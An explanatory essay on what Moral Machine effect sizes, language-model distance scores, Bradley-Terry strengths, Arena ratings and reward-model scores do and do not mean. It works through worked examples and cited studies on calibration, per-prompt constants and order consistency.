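| Visitors more often spared | Rather than | Effect | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters | Fewer characters | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| The young | The elderly | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Pedestrians crossing legally | Pedestrians crossing illegally | 0.35 | 67.5% |
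| People of higher status | People of lower status | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| The fit | The large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women | Men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Those who live if the car stays on course | Those who live if it swerves | 0.06 | 53% |

### What 0.49 means

Awad and colleagues explain in the supplement to their paper that the two groups in an age dilemma always differed in age. An effect of 0.49 therefore means that visitors spared the young in (1 + 0.49)/2, or 74.5%, of these dilemmas and the old in 25.5%. If the computer had tossed a separate coin for each group's age, the same effect would mean that visitors spared the young 99% of the time when the groups differed in age.

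"Young" here means "younger". The 74.5% is an average over all the age dilemmas, which set children against adults, adults against the elderly, and children against the elderly. It isn't the rate at which visitors chose a child over an elderly person.

The ranking of the effects also depends on how the groups were paired. Late in the study, the site added a few dilemmas in which both groups were of the same type, such as men against men. Awad and colleagues left these out of their main results. They expected that including these dilemmas with equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, status, fitness and gender, leave the effect of number unchanged, and increase the other three. Age would then fall to about 0.25 and species to 0.29, while legal crossing would exceed 0.35. The three largest effects would be number, legality and species, even though no one's preferences had changed.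 Awad and colleagues considered equal weighting an unfair comparison, and the rates in the table do compare the factors on more equal terms. But the "strongest preferences" in a list of AMCEs partly reflect the study's design.

### From effects to building blocks

Awad and colleagues wrote that the preferences for sparing humans, more lives and the young may be "essential building blocks for machine ethics", or at least essential topics for policymakers. They compared these preferences with rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017. The rules put human life above animal life, which matches the results. They leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but Awad and colleagues said there would be "strong public agreement" with programming cars to do so. The rules prohibit any distinction by age, which conflicts with the preference for sparing the young (an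 effect of 0.49).

Does an effect of this size show public agreement? Let $q$ be the share of visitors who spare the younger group more often than not. These visitors can spare it at most every time, and everyone else spares it at most half of the time. If each visitor counts equally, then

$$0.745 \le q + \tfrac12(1-q), \quad\text{so}\quad q \ge 0.49.$$

The same algebra works for every row of the table. When the sides always differ, the effect is the smallest possible share of people who lean that way. So at least 51% of visitors, a bare majority, must have leaned toward saving more lives. The effect for age, 0.49, doesn't guarantee a majority, because it would be the same if 49% of visitors always saved the younger group and 51% paid no attention to age.

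The true shares are probably much higher. Awad and colleagues divided the visitors by age, gender, income, education, politics and religion, and none of these divisions produced groups with opposite preferences on average. Differences between countries were larger. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a cluster of mostly Latin American ones. Bigman and Gray (2020) provide more direct evidence in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. When they gave people only two options, a car programmed to save children or one programmed to save the elderly, 96.1% chose to save the children. When the choice was between saving more people and saving fewer, 99.6% chose to save more.

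The effects are less useful for settling conflicts between principles. Awad and colleagues introduce their subject with a car that must either hit one jaywalking teenager or sacrifice its three elderly passengers. None of the twelve structured dilemmas sets age against number like this. In the age dilemmas, both groups have the same number of characters, and in the number dilemmas, the larger group has the same characters as the smaller one plus some extras. Age and number can conflict only in the random thirteenth dilemma. The effects of 0.51 and 0.49 come from separate sets of questions, so the small gap between them does not show that visitors would save three old people over one young one.

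Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers need not follow public opinion, and that the data should not be "the final word on societal preferences". In a footnote in the supplement, they added that they were not suggesting cars should discriminate by any of the site's categories. They also acknowledged that their scenarios presented characters' ages and fates as certain, though no real car's sensors could make them so. They did argue that people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant, so a government that gives children no special status should be ready to explain why.

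Some critics thought even this gave the data too large a role. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) objected in a letter to *Nature* titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the philosopher John Harris attacked the idea that one should find out what the public prefers and program cars accordingly. According to Paulo and colleagues, he compared this to settling whether the world is flat by asking what people would like the answer to be. Paulo and colleagues reply that individual moral philosophers can be wrong just as majorities can, and that democratic lawmaking may reasonably take public preferences into account. This is a fair defence of collecting such data, but it does not settle whether the visitors' clicks reveal what they want the rule to be.

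### The missing option

Bigman and Gray suspected that the Moral Machine's effect sizes don't show how people want self-driving cars to be programmed, because nobody on the site could say that a car should treat people equally. In their main study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered direct questions about how to program these cars. A random half had to choose which group the car should kill. The others could also choose to have it treat both groups equally.

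With this option, the share choosing to save children over the elderly fell from 96.1% to 22.2%, and 77.3% chose equal treatment. The change was larger for gender, where 87.7% saved women when they had to choose but 97.9% chose equal treatment when they could. Because Bigman and Gray assigned people at random, the two groups should have held much the same views. Roughly three quarters of people would therefore save the child if someone had to die, but would not choose that as the car's rule when equal treatment was an option. These answers are consistent because the first is about which of two deaths is worse and the second is about what a machine should take into account.

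Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that forces visitors to choose between black and white people. The totals might well reveal a racial bias, but they wouldn't show that anyone wants self-driving cars to discriminate by race.

However, the wording of the new option mattered. It was the only one of the three that didn't mention killing, so some people may have thought it meant nobody would die. A further study of 843 Americans replaced it with a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. This time 38.8% chose to save the young and 61.1% chose the car that ignores age. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to favour people who obey the law. The participants came from a different online panel, so the wording may not explain the whole change.

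In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues noted that the new wording had cut support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points for half of the questions. Harsher wording, such as a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", might cut it further. They also argued that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have based their choices on the other factors alone. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have vanished.

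The age effect would have vanished only if nearly everyone had ignored age. Suppose the visitors had held the views of Bigman and Gray's second sample, with 38.8% always saving the younger group, 0.1% always saving the older one and 61.1% ignoring age. The effect would have been 0.388 − 0.001, or about 0.39. Most readers would still call that a strong preference for the young, even though a clear majority would have wanted cars to ignore age.

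The reply also reported new data from a page that visitors could open after a session, which had a slider for each of the nine factors. The age slider ran from a picture of a baby to one of an elderly person, and visitors could express equality by leaving it in the middle or moving it there. More than 99% of those who saw the page, or 585,531 people, moved at least one slider. Their answers still clearly favored humans over pets, more lives, the young and legal crossing, and equality was not the most common answer for any of these. It was the most common answer for gender, fitness, pedestrians and staying on course.

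Status was the exception. Visitors had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas, but on the slider they most often chose to treat them equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that choices in the dilemmas reflected an implicit bias that people would be unhappy to see a car act on. Status and legal crossing both have an effect of 0.35, so nobody could have told from the AMCEs that visitors would keep their preference for people crossing legally but drop the one for people of higher status.

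Even the project's opponents have read the effects as endorsements. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) says the data indicate that people support "favoring the fit and wealthy". Visitors chose to spare the fit 58% of the time when they had to choose someone. When they could ask for equal treatment instead, that was their most common answer for both fitness and wealth.

The slider results are weaker evidence of a preference for sparing the young than they appear. Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices they had just made, and Paulo and colleagues point out that people may be reluctant to contradict themselves. Awad and colleagues partly addressed this by looking separately at people who had moved a given slider, and found the same pattern. But that group would include anyone who moved the age slider only from strongly to mildly favouring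 the young, and the starting position may still have influenced where they left it.

With less loaded wording, the two sides disagree on fewer points than it first appears. Both find that people want cars to save more lives and to ignore gender, fitness and status, and both find some support for favouring people who cross legally. They clearly disagree about age, which is one of the three proposed building blocks.

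### What "equal" could mean

A car that treats a child and an elderly person equally still needs a way to decide what to do when it can't avoid hitting one of them. Paulo and colleagues distinguish two natural interpretations of equal treatment. One is impartiality, in which the car ignores personal features and follows some other rule, such as staying in its lane. The other is random choice. Some people might also prefer to leave the decision to experts.

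These interpretations have very different consequences when the groups differ in size. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 39.7% of participants chose equal treatment over saving more people. If they meant a coin toss, the larger group would die about half the time, although almost nobody (0.3%) chose to save the smaller group. If they meant that every life should count the same, they may have agreed with the 60% who chose to save more, since the equal value of lives is a standard argument for saving the larger group.

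In Bigman and Gray's third study, 993 Americans chose between two cars. One used only features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also used age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the choices, which suggests that people want a car to ignore personal features. But neither car chose at random, so the study can't show how many people would have preferred one that did.

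### Distance from the human effects

Since 2024, researchers have put Moral Machine dilemmas to language models and measured how far the models' choices are from the visitors'. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models on thousands of dilemmas each and required the answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". They calculated nine AMCEs for every model and took the Euclidean distance from the human ones:

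$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (m_k - h_k)^2},$$

where $m_k$ is the model's effect for factor $k$ and $h_k$ is the human effect. The distances ran from 0.6, for a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, to 2.0 for two small Gemma 2 models. bin Ahmad and Takemoto treat a smaller distance as closer alignment with human moral judgment.

Take age alone, and suppose that 74.5% of people would save the younger group in every age dilemma. A model that always saves the younger group agrees with the majority every time, but its effect is 1, which is 0.51 from the human value of 0.49. A model that saves the younger group at random 74.5% of the time has an effect of 0.49 and a distance of zero, although it goes against the majority in a quarter of dilemmas. It also matches a randomly chosen person less often, with a probability of 0.745² + 0.255² = 62%, compared with 74.5% for the model that always saves the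 younger group.

The human effect is an average over many people, while the model's effect describes a single decision-maker. A visitor who always saves humans over pets has a personal effect of 1, but the human figure is 0.58 because it also includes people who sometimes save pets. According to bin Ahmad and Takemoto, GPT-4's effects for species and number exceed 0.9, and they warn that language models show "excessive" emphasis on some principles. But they compare the models only with the human average, so they cannot show that GPT-4 is more rigid than a typical visitor.

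We can use the human effects to work out how some imaginary models would score on all nine factors:

| Imaginary model | Distance |
|---|---|
| Always spares the group that visitors favour on species, number, age, status, fitness and gender | 1.65 |
| Tosses a coin | 1.07 |
| Ignores age, gender, fitness and status, and matches the human effects otherwise | 0.63 |
| Matches all nine human effects | 0 |

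The coin does better than the model that always sides with the majority on the six traits, and better than several real models. The open-source models had a median distance of 1.2, the same as Claude 3 Opus's distance. The model in the third row is close to the car that 89.9% of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred, but the metric counts not discriminating as misalignment.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, used choice rates instead of effects. They tested 19 models in 107 languages on dilemmas about the six traits. A rate is (1 + effect)/2, so distances between rates are half as large as distances between the corresponding effects, and their scores are not directly comparable with bin Ahmad and Takemoto's. GPT-4o Mini had the worst score, mainly because of what Jin and colleagues call a "lack of diversity". For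 example, it always saved humans over animals. Llama 3.1 70B was one of only three models that scored below 0.6 (lower is better), and Jin and colleagues credit it with capturing the nuances of human judgment.

Some of that apparent nuance could come from the order in which the two groups are presented. Jin and colleagues presented every dilemma in both orders, so a model that always saves whichever group comes first would have a rate of 50% on every trait. Using the worldwide rates, its distance from humans would be about 0.5, which is smaller than the distance for at least 16 of the 19 models. They also set the models' temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the answers. A rate of 75% then means that the answer changed with the characters, the language or the order, and only some of those changes reflect anything like a moral judgment.

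The models had no equality option either. Newer ones often declined to choose between lives, so Jin and colleagues began their answers with words that led into a choice. When the researchers altered four models to make them refuse less, the models' scores improved. A refusal might be a generic safety response, or the closest a model can come to the answer that most of Bigman and Gray's participants gave. Jin and colleagues say that the human data describe how people respond, not how systems should act.

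Matching average rates makes sense if the aim is to simulate the site's visitors, for example to predict how a similar crowd would answer new dilemmas. A very small distance also rules out some failures. Any model within 0.49 of the human effects must favour the young on balance, because a model with no such preference would be 0.49 away on age alone. A large distance is harder to interpret because it can come from preferring pets to people or from saving people every time, and only the separate effects show which. bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that the two smallest Gemma 2 models had an effect of −0.4 for number, so they tended to save the smaller group. That looks like a real defect, and it can be found from this effect without calculating any distance.

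### Larger models and smaller distances

The largest study of this kind so far is Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, published in January. It covers 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Distance from the human effects fell as models grew, following

$$D \propto S^{-0.10 \pm 0.01},$$

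where $S$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger is about 21% closer to the human effects on average, and halving the distance takes roughly a thousandfold increase in size. Size accounts for half of the variation between models ($R^2 = 0.50$). Larger models also differ less from one another.

Models that reason at length before answering were closer to the human effects, especially if they were small. Takemoto's coefficients imply that the distance from the human effects is about 30% shorter for a reasoning model with one billion parameters, and 9% shorter for one with 100 billion, than for other models of the same size. Release date made no detectable difference after accounting for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend had little time to appear.

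The pattern held across model families, but the metric doesn't support Takemoto's description of it as more reliable "moral judgment". In the simplest of the fitted equations, a typical model needs around 15 billion parameters to get closer to human preferences than the coin, whose distance is 1.07. Smaller models typically score worse than having no preferences at all, so they must have strong preferences that either oppose the human ones or greatly exceed them. A model could therefore shorten the distance by no longer favoring pets over people, which would be an improvement, or by saving people less consistently, which few would want in a car.

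bin Ahmad and Takemoto's earlier results suggest that at least some of the trend is improvement of the first kind. The Llama models with one and three billion parameters slightly favoured pets over humans, while those with 70 billion favoured humans about as strongly as visitors did. Takemoto has published all nine effects for each of the 75 configurations, so other researchers could check how much of the trend comes from such reversals. Takemoto also cautions that nobody has yet tested whether a shorter distance corresponds to better moral judgment in practice, and suggests having people evaluate the models' decisions directly.

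## Scores read as probabilities

AMCEs and marginal means are averages of choices people made. The Bradley-Terry model predicts choices, including ones nobody has faced, so its scores are easy to mistake for probabilities. Under the right conditions, the difference between two scores can be converted into a probability.

### Two forms of one model

In the original form, every option $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and the model predicts that people pick $i$ over $j$ with probability

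$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

An option with strength 3 thus gets 75% of the choices against an option with strength 1. Lambert describes the switch to the second form, which sets $p_i = e^{r_i}$ so that strengths can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

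Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, or sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Reward scores and the strengths in the job-advice example are both on this logarithmic scale.

If three options have strengths 0, 1 and 2, the stronger option's predicted share is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2. Each unit multiplies the odds by 2.72, so the second unit raises them from 2.72:1 to 7.39:1 but adds only 15 percentage points to the share.

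The usual way to fit the strengths is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed choices as probable as possible. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times people picked $i$ over $j$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \ln \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $r_i$ is zero. Writing $n_{ij}$ for the number of times $i$ met $j$, this works out to

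$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The left side is the number of choices that option $i$ won, and the right side is the number the model expects it to win. So the fitted model always gets each option's total right. It may still get individual pairs wrong, as in this invented example with 100 comparisons per pair:

| Pair | Actual share for the first | Fitted model's prediction |
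|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 68% |
| B or C | 60% | 68% |
| A or C | 90% | 82% |

A wins 150 of its 200 comparisons in both columns, but no set of strengths can reproduce all three shares. In a Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. That gives 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, far below the actual 9 to 1. This could happen if C is a copy of A with one obvious mistake, so nearly everyone picks A over C, while B takes a different approach, so comparisons with B depend more on taste.

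Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that would make the Bradley-Terry model exactly true. Every response has a fixed utility, each rater perceives it with a personal error, and the difference between a rater's errors on two responses follows a logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is the model that psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The choice of distribution matters little for close contests and more for lopsided ones. If a utility gap of one step gives the stronger option 73% of the choices in both models, a gap of two steps gives it 88% in Bradley-Terry and 89% in Thurstone's. At four steps, the weaker option gets 1.8% in Bradley-Terry and 0.7% in Thurstone's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the Bradley-Terry model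 as a local approximation and does not claim that human values are single numbers or follow a logistic curve.

What the model licenses is therefore fairly narrow. If it fits, the gap between two strengths gives the preference share of one option over the other, among people like those who made the choices and for options like those they compared. (When it doesn't fit, the strengths also depend on which options met most often.)

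The population of judges can matter a great deal. *Whose Gold?* (2026) uses MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons of replies from six chatbots, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs, and the two experts disagreed with each other half of the time. Yet both groups' judgments produced the same ranking of the six chatbots. So a ranking can hold for populations whose members choose quite differently.

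### Leaderboard ratings

The best-known Bradley-Terry strengths are the chatbot ratings on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena). University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) recounts that the site once used Elo, the rating system of competitive chess. Elo adjusts ratings after each contest, and the operator's choice of how far one win or loss moves them can affect the rankings. Arena's *FAQ* now describes the ratings as Bradley-Terry strengths, which it calls similar to Elo but easier to extend. Arena counts only votes that visitors cast before learning the models' names.

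The published numbers are in the same range as chess ratings because Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1000. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls this step "purely cosmetic", since it changes no prediction. On the usual Elo scale, ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$ predict

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}.$$

| Rating gap | Predicted share of votes for the higher-rated model |
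|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The formula uses powers of 10, whereas the logistic function uses powers of $e$. If someone multiplied natural-log strengths by 400 instead, a gap of 100 would correspond to a share of only 56%, so readers need to know the base before they can convert a gap into a share.

A 100-point gap between two models means that the higher-rated one is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them. It doesn't measure how much better its replies are. Arena adds an arbitrary 1,000 to every rating, so a model rated 1,500 isn't 50% better than one rated 1,000. Different kinds of models could also reach the same 64%. One might write slightly better replies to everything. Another might win 92% of votes on a third of prompts, such as coding questions, and split the votes evenly on the rest. The gap is 100 points in both cases,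 but a programmer and a novelist should draw different conclusions from them.

Some of Arena's leaderboards also control for style. They add features of the replies to the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate the effect of style on votes separately. A gap between two style-controlled ratings predicts how votes would split if the two models' replies matched on those features. The higher-rated model's share of real votes may be different, because styles differ in real battles.

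The ratings come with statistical uncertainty. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, and usually gets more. If those 1,000 votes come from close contests with opponents whose ratings are already well known, the standard error of the new model's strength is about $1/\sqrt{1000 \times 0.25} = 0.063$, which makes the 95% confidence interval roughly ±22 Elo points. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank to show this uncertainty. The best rank in a model's spread is one more than the number of models whose whole confidence intervals lie above its own, and Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. The confidence intervals account only for random variation in the votes, not for any differences between Arena's visitors and the people who will use the chatbot.

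### A free constant for each prompt

Leaderboards have many comparisons for each model they score. Sun and colleagues cite an Arena dataset with 130 models and more than 1.7 million votes, or over 26,000 comparisons per model. In the data for a reward model, each response typically appears in just one comparison. That is too little to estimate a separate strength for every response, so a network has to predict the strengths from the text.

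The two kinds of data also differ in how the comparisons connect. On a leaderboard, a chain of battles links each model to every other, so only one constant is arbitrary, the one that shifts all ratings together. Reward-model data usually compares two responses to the same prompt, and nothing links responses to different prompts. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the training loss is

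$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big).$$

Now add to every score a constant $c(x)$ that may differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for all responses to one prompt:

$$\big[r(x,y^+) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y^-) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-).$$

Adding the same constant to a reward model's scores for every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels. A dataset with 10,000 prompts therefore leaves 10,000 constants undetermined. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise*, the constants also don't affect accuracy on pairs or which response to a prompt scores highest, so the standard tests of reward models can't detect them.

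The invented scores below come from two reward models with the same loss. Both models score the three replies about the job abroad and two poems that answer a different prompt. The second model scores each job reply 5 points lower than the first does, and each poem 3 points higher.

| Reply | First model's score | Sigmoid of the score | Second model's score | Sigmoid of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
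| Job advice A | 5.00 | 99% | 0.00 | 50% |
| Job advice B | 4.59 | 99% | −0.41 | 40% |
| Job advice C | 3.90 | 98% | −1.10 | 25% |
| Poem P | 1.00 | 73% | 4.00 | 98% |
| Poem Q | −1.00 | 27% | 2.00 | 88% |

Both models predict that 60% of people will pick A over B and that 88% will pick P over Q. Their predictions match for every comparison that could appear in the training data, but the models imply opposite answers to several questions that engineers might be tempted to ask.

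A reward score doesn't directly give the probability that a reply is good. Applying the sigmoid to a single score produces a number between 0 and 1, which is the predicted share of preferences for that reply over an imaginary reply to the same prompt that scores exactly zero. In the second model, reply A scores zero, so the percentages for job advice are the shares against A. In the first model, no one knows what a reply with a score of zero would look like, so the 99% has no practical meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same warning and recommends a separate calibration step before using reward scores for tasks that need a probability, such as deciding whether a response is safe to show.

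This objection applies less to a kind of reward model that Sun and colleagues describe, an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The sigmoid of its score is meant to be the probability that the response beats a randomly drawn opponent. This differs from the probability that the response is good, because a mediocre response can win most of its comparisons if the others are worse.

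A second mistake is to give meaning to zero or some other fixed threshold. A filter that removes everything scored below zero would discard only poem Q under the first model, and only job advice B and C under the second. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how well thresholds carry over to new data, using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of chatbot responses from 0 to 4, and a later dataset called HelpSteer2. For five of six reward models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses from one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2. Some of the increase may reflect better responses in HelpSteer2, since the two datasets draw on different sources, but a threshold set to keep the top 30% would still keep a very different fraction of the new data.

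Averages across prompts can mislead in the same way. The first model's average score is higher for job advice (4.50) than for poems (0), but the second model's is higher for poems (3.00) than for job advice (−0.50). Someone who saw only the first model's averages might conclude that the chatbot's poems need improvement.

Comparing two chatbots by their average scores on the same prompts is safer, because each prompt's constant cancels. But the difference between the averages is a mean of log-odds, and converting it to a win rate can give the wrong winner. Suppose one chatbot's reply scores 4 points higher than its rival's on one prompt and 1 point lower on three others. The average gap is +0.25, and the sigmoid of 0.25 is 56%. But the chatbot's predicted win rates on the four prompts are 98%, 27%, 27% and 27%, which average 45%.

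### What the learned constants contain

The loss leaves the constants free, but the ones a trained network ends up with are not random. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled 1,512 HelpSteer responses to 378 prompts and selected the 454 that each of six reward models scored highest. Human helpfulness ratings averaged 3.20 to 3.33 for the selected responses, compared with 2.83 for the whole pool. They then estimated each prompt's constant from the scores of other responses to it, subtracted the estimate, and selected again. This left the order within each prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

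Three of the six models had learned from ratings, which do determine the constants, since a model that scores every response to a prompt too high will get all the ratings for that prompt wrong. The other three had learned only from comparisons. Subtracting the constants lowered the results for these three by 0.15 to 0.33 points, at least as much as for the models that learned from ratings. A likely reason is that a network uses the same weights for every prompt. If it learns that evasive replies lose to direct ones, it will tend to give evasive replies low scores even on prompts where all the replies are evasive.

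Comparing reward scores across prompts can work, but the training doesn't guarantee it. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores, but essentially none of the variation in people's ratings. A filter based on those scores would favour some prompts over others without support from the ratings.

Engineers who need scores that are comparable across prompts can train a model to produce them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained pairs of models that were identical except that one had an extra loss term, which pulled its average score for each prompt toward the average human rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with the extra term ordered 75.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the other. But it was the better filter despite its lower accuracy on pairs. When each model selected the best 30% of responses across prompts,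 people had rated its selection 0.12 points higher.

Another option is to ask people to compare responses to different prompts, which would link the constants directly. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. They also show that, under certain assumptions about how quality varies, responses to different prompts tend to be further apart in quality and are therefore easier to label correctly. But people would have to be able to judge, for example, whether an answer about taxes is better than a limerick. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) states that this requires a single reward function behind people's judgments of all prompts. That is plausible for two wordings of the same question but much less so for unrelated tasks.

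### The right order and the right shares

A reward model's comparisons of responses to the same prompt can be judged on accuracy and calibration. Accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. Calibration is how closely its predicted preference rates match the actual rates. Across all the pairs for which a calibrated model predicts 70%, people pick the higher-scored response 70% of the time.

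Multiplying every score by three doesn't change the order of the responses, so accuracy stays the same. But it cubes the odds, which raises the predicted shares in the job-advice example from 60%, 67% and 75% to 77%, 89% and 96%.

Unlike the constants, the scale of the scores affects the training loss, so training should in principle produce calibrated gaps between scores. But when several people have judged a pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. The model then learns to predict the majority choice of a small panel instead of the share of people who prefer each response. Even a model that fit these labels perfectly would exaggerate how much people agree. For example, if 75% of people prefer a response, the majority of three randomly chosen raters will prefer it 84% of the time, and the majority of five will 90% of the time.

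To compare predicted shares with real ones, researchers need several people's judgments of each pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used MultiPref, with four judgments per pair, and individual ratings from HelpSteer2, with three to five. People's preferences clearly diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then measured how strongly reward models favoured whichever response they scored higher. These are the average predicted shares on MultiPref:

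| Reward model | No rater rejected the majority's choice | Most raters called it a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, a leading open model at the time | 84% | 76% |
| Trained by the researchers on majority choices | 79% | 66% |
| Trained by the researchers on every rater's choice | 67% | 58% |

For ties, a calibrated model should predict something near 50%. Each average is the share for the response the model favoured, so it can't fall below 50%, but that doesn't explain a figure as high as 76%. Training on every rater's choice lowered the figure for ties to 58%. It also lowered the figure for pairs on which nobody dissented to 67%, which is probably too low. All of these models favoured one response about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues found that models that predict a range of ratings for each response, instead of a single score, were considerably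 better at telling divisive pairs from pairs on which people agreed.

Averages like these are a fairly coarse test, and four raters give only a rough idea of what a population would choose. Better data would help, but *Whose Gold?* notes that few datasets keep several people's individual judgments of the same pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found four datasets suitable for training reward models on the share of raters who prefer each response.

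Some calibration errors are easy to repair after training. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) did this for Skywork 27B and an older model, Beaver 7B. The method sorts pairs into bins by predicted share, then replaces each prediction with the actual share in its bin, as measured on half of the data. The corrected predictions matched the observed labels better for both models. But this kind of correction makes predictions right only on average. Suppose a model predicts 70% for two pairs whose true shares are 90% and 50%. The predictions are perfectly calibrated, but we can't tell from them which pair is divisive.

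Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small group of reward functions, each of which votes for the response it scores higher. They aim for a stricter standard, in which the share of votes for a response matches the share of people who prefer it, for every pair of responses. Such a group can reproduce the shares of 60%, 60% and 90% that the Bradley-Terry model above could not. If three of ten functions rank A over B over C, three rank A over C over B, three rank B over A over C, and one ranks C over B over A, then six vote for A over B, six for B over C, and nine for A over C.

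Halpern and colleagues found that their groups had a smaller error than the best possible single reward function. This is weaker evidence about ordinary reward models than it seems, because a single function counts as one vote in their test, so its predicted share is always 0% or 100%. A Bradley-Terry model that turns the gap between scores into a share could do much better.

Another recent paper, *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026), tested whether probabilities derived from reward models' scores match how often the models are correct. It used RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model scores four responses and should give the highest score to the best one, and converted the scores into probabilities with a Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two options. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated. The link was strongest for safety and for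 noticing off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

This test measures calibration against the benchmark's answers, not people's votes, and one score can't always be calibrated to both. If 30% of raters prefer a wrong answer to a mathematics problem over the right one, a model that predicts votes should give the right answer a probability of 70%, while a model that predicts correctness should give it close to 100%. Anyone who calls a reward model calibrated should therefore specify whether it is calibrated to votes or to correct answers.

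### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that most of this doesn't matter for the main job of a reward model, which is to find good responses. For that job, they say, the learned scores only have to put responses in the same order as the true reward. They call this property order consistency. If $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one, then for any two prompt-response pairs

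$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0.$$

Any increasing function of the true reward ranks responses correctly, however badly it distorts the gaps between their scores. Sun and colleagues compare reward models to image classifiers, which are often overconfident but still useful because they are accurate. Calibration is harder to achieve, and giving it up allows simpler methods, such as a classifier that scores one response at a time. Across more than 12,000 training runs with six language models, they found these classifiers to be an effective alternative to Bradley-Terry reward models.

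Nobody observes the true reward, but it can be proved that a model which agrees closely enough with imperfect raters must mostly agree with the true order. To guarantee the correct order on about 75% of pairs, the model would have to agree with the raters 99.75% of the time, and the raters would have to be right at least 97% of the time on nearly every pair. Real raters are nowhere near this consistent. This is a worst-case guarantee, though, so reward models may do much better in practice.

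The central argument doesn't depend on that proof, and it is correct for choosing the best of several answers to one prompt. If a chatbot drafts 16 replies and shows the user the one with the highest score, then tripling the scores, squashing them or adding a constant will never change which reply the user sees. Here even the order across prompts is irrelevant. Other uses require more:

| Use of the scores | What they have to get right |
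|---|---|
| Showing the best of several replies to one prompt | The order within each prompt |
| Keeping the best 30% of replies to many prompts | The order across prompts |
| Asking a person to decide close calls | The predicted share for each pair |
| Blocking every reply below a fixed score | What that score means on every prompt, including new ones |

Sun and colleagues' definition of order consistency covers pairs from different prompts, so a fully order-consistent model could also filter a dataset. But comparisons within prompts can't establish full consistency, because the free constants can reverse the order of any pair from different prompts.

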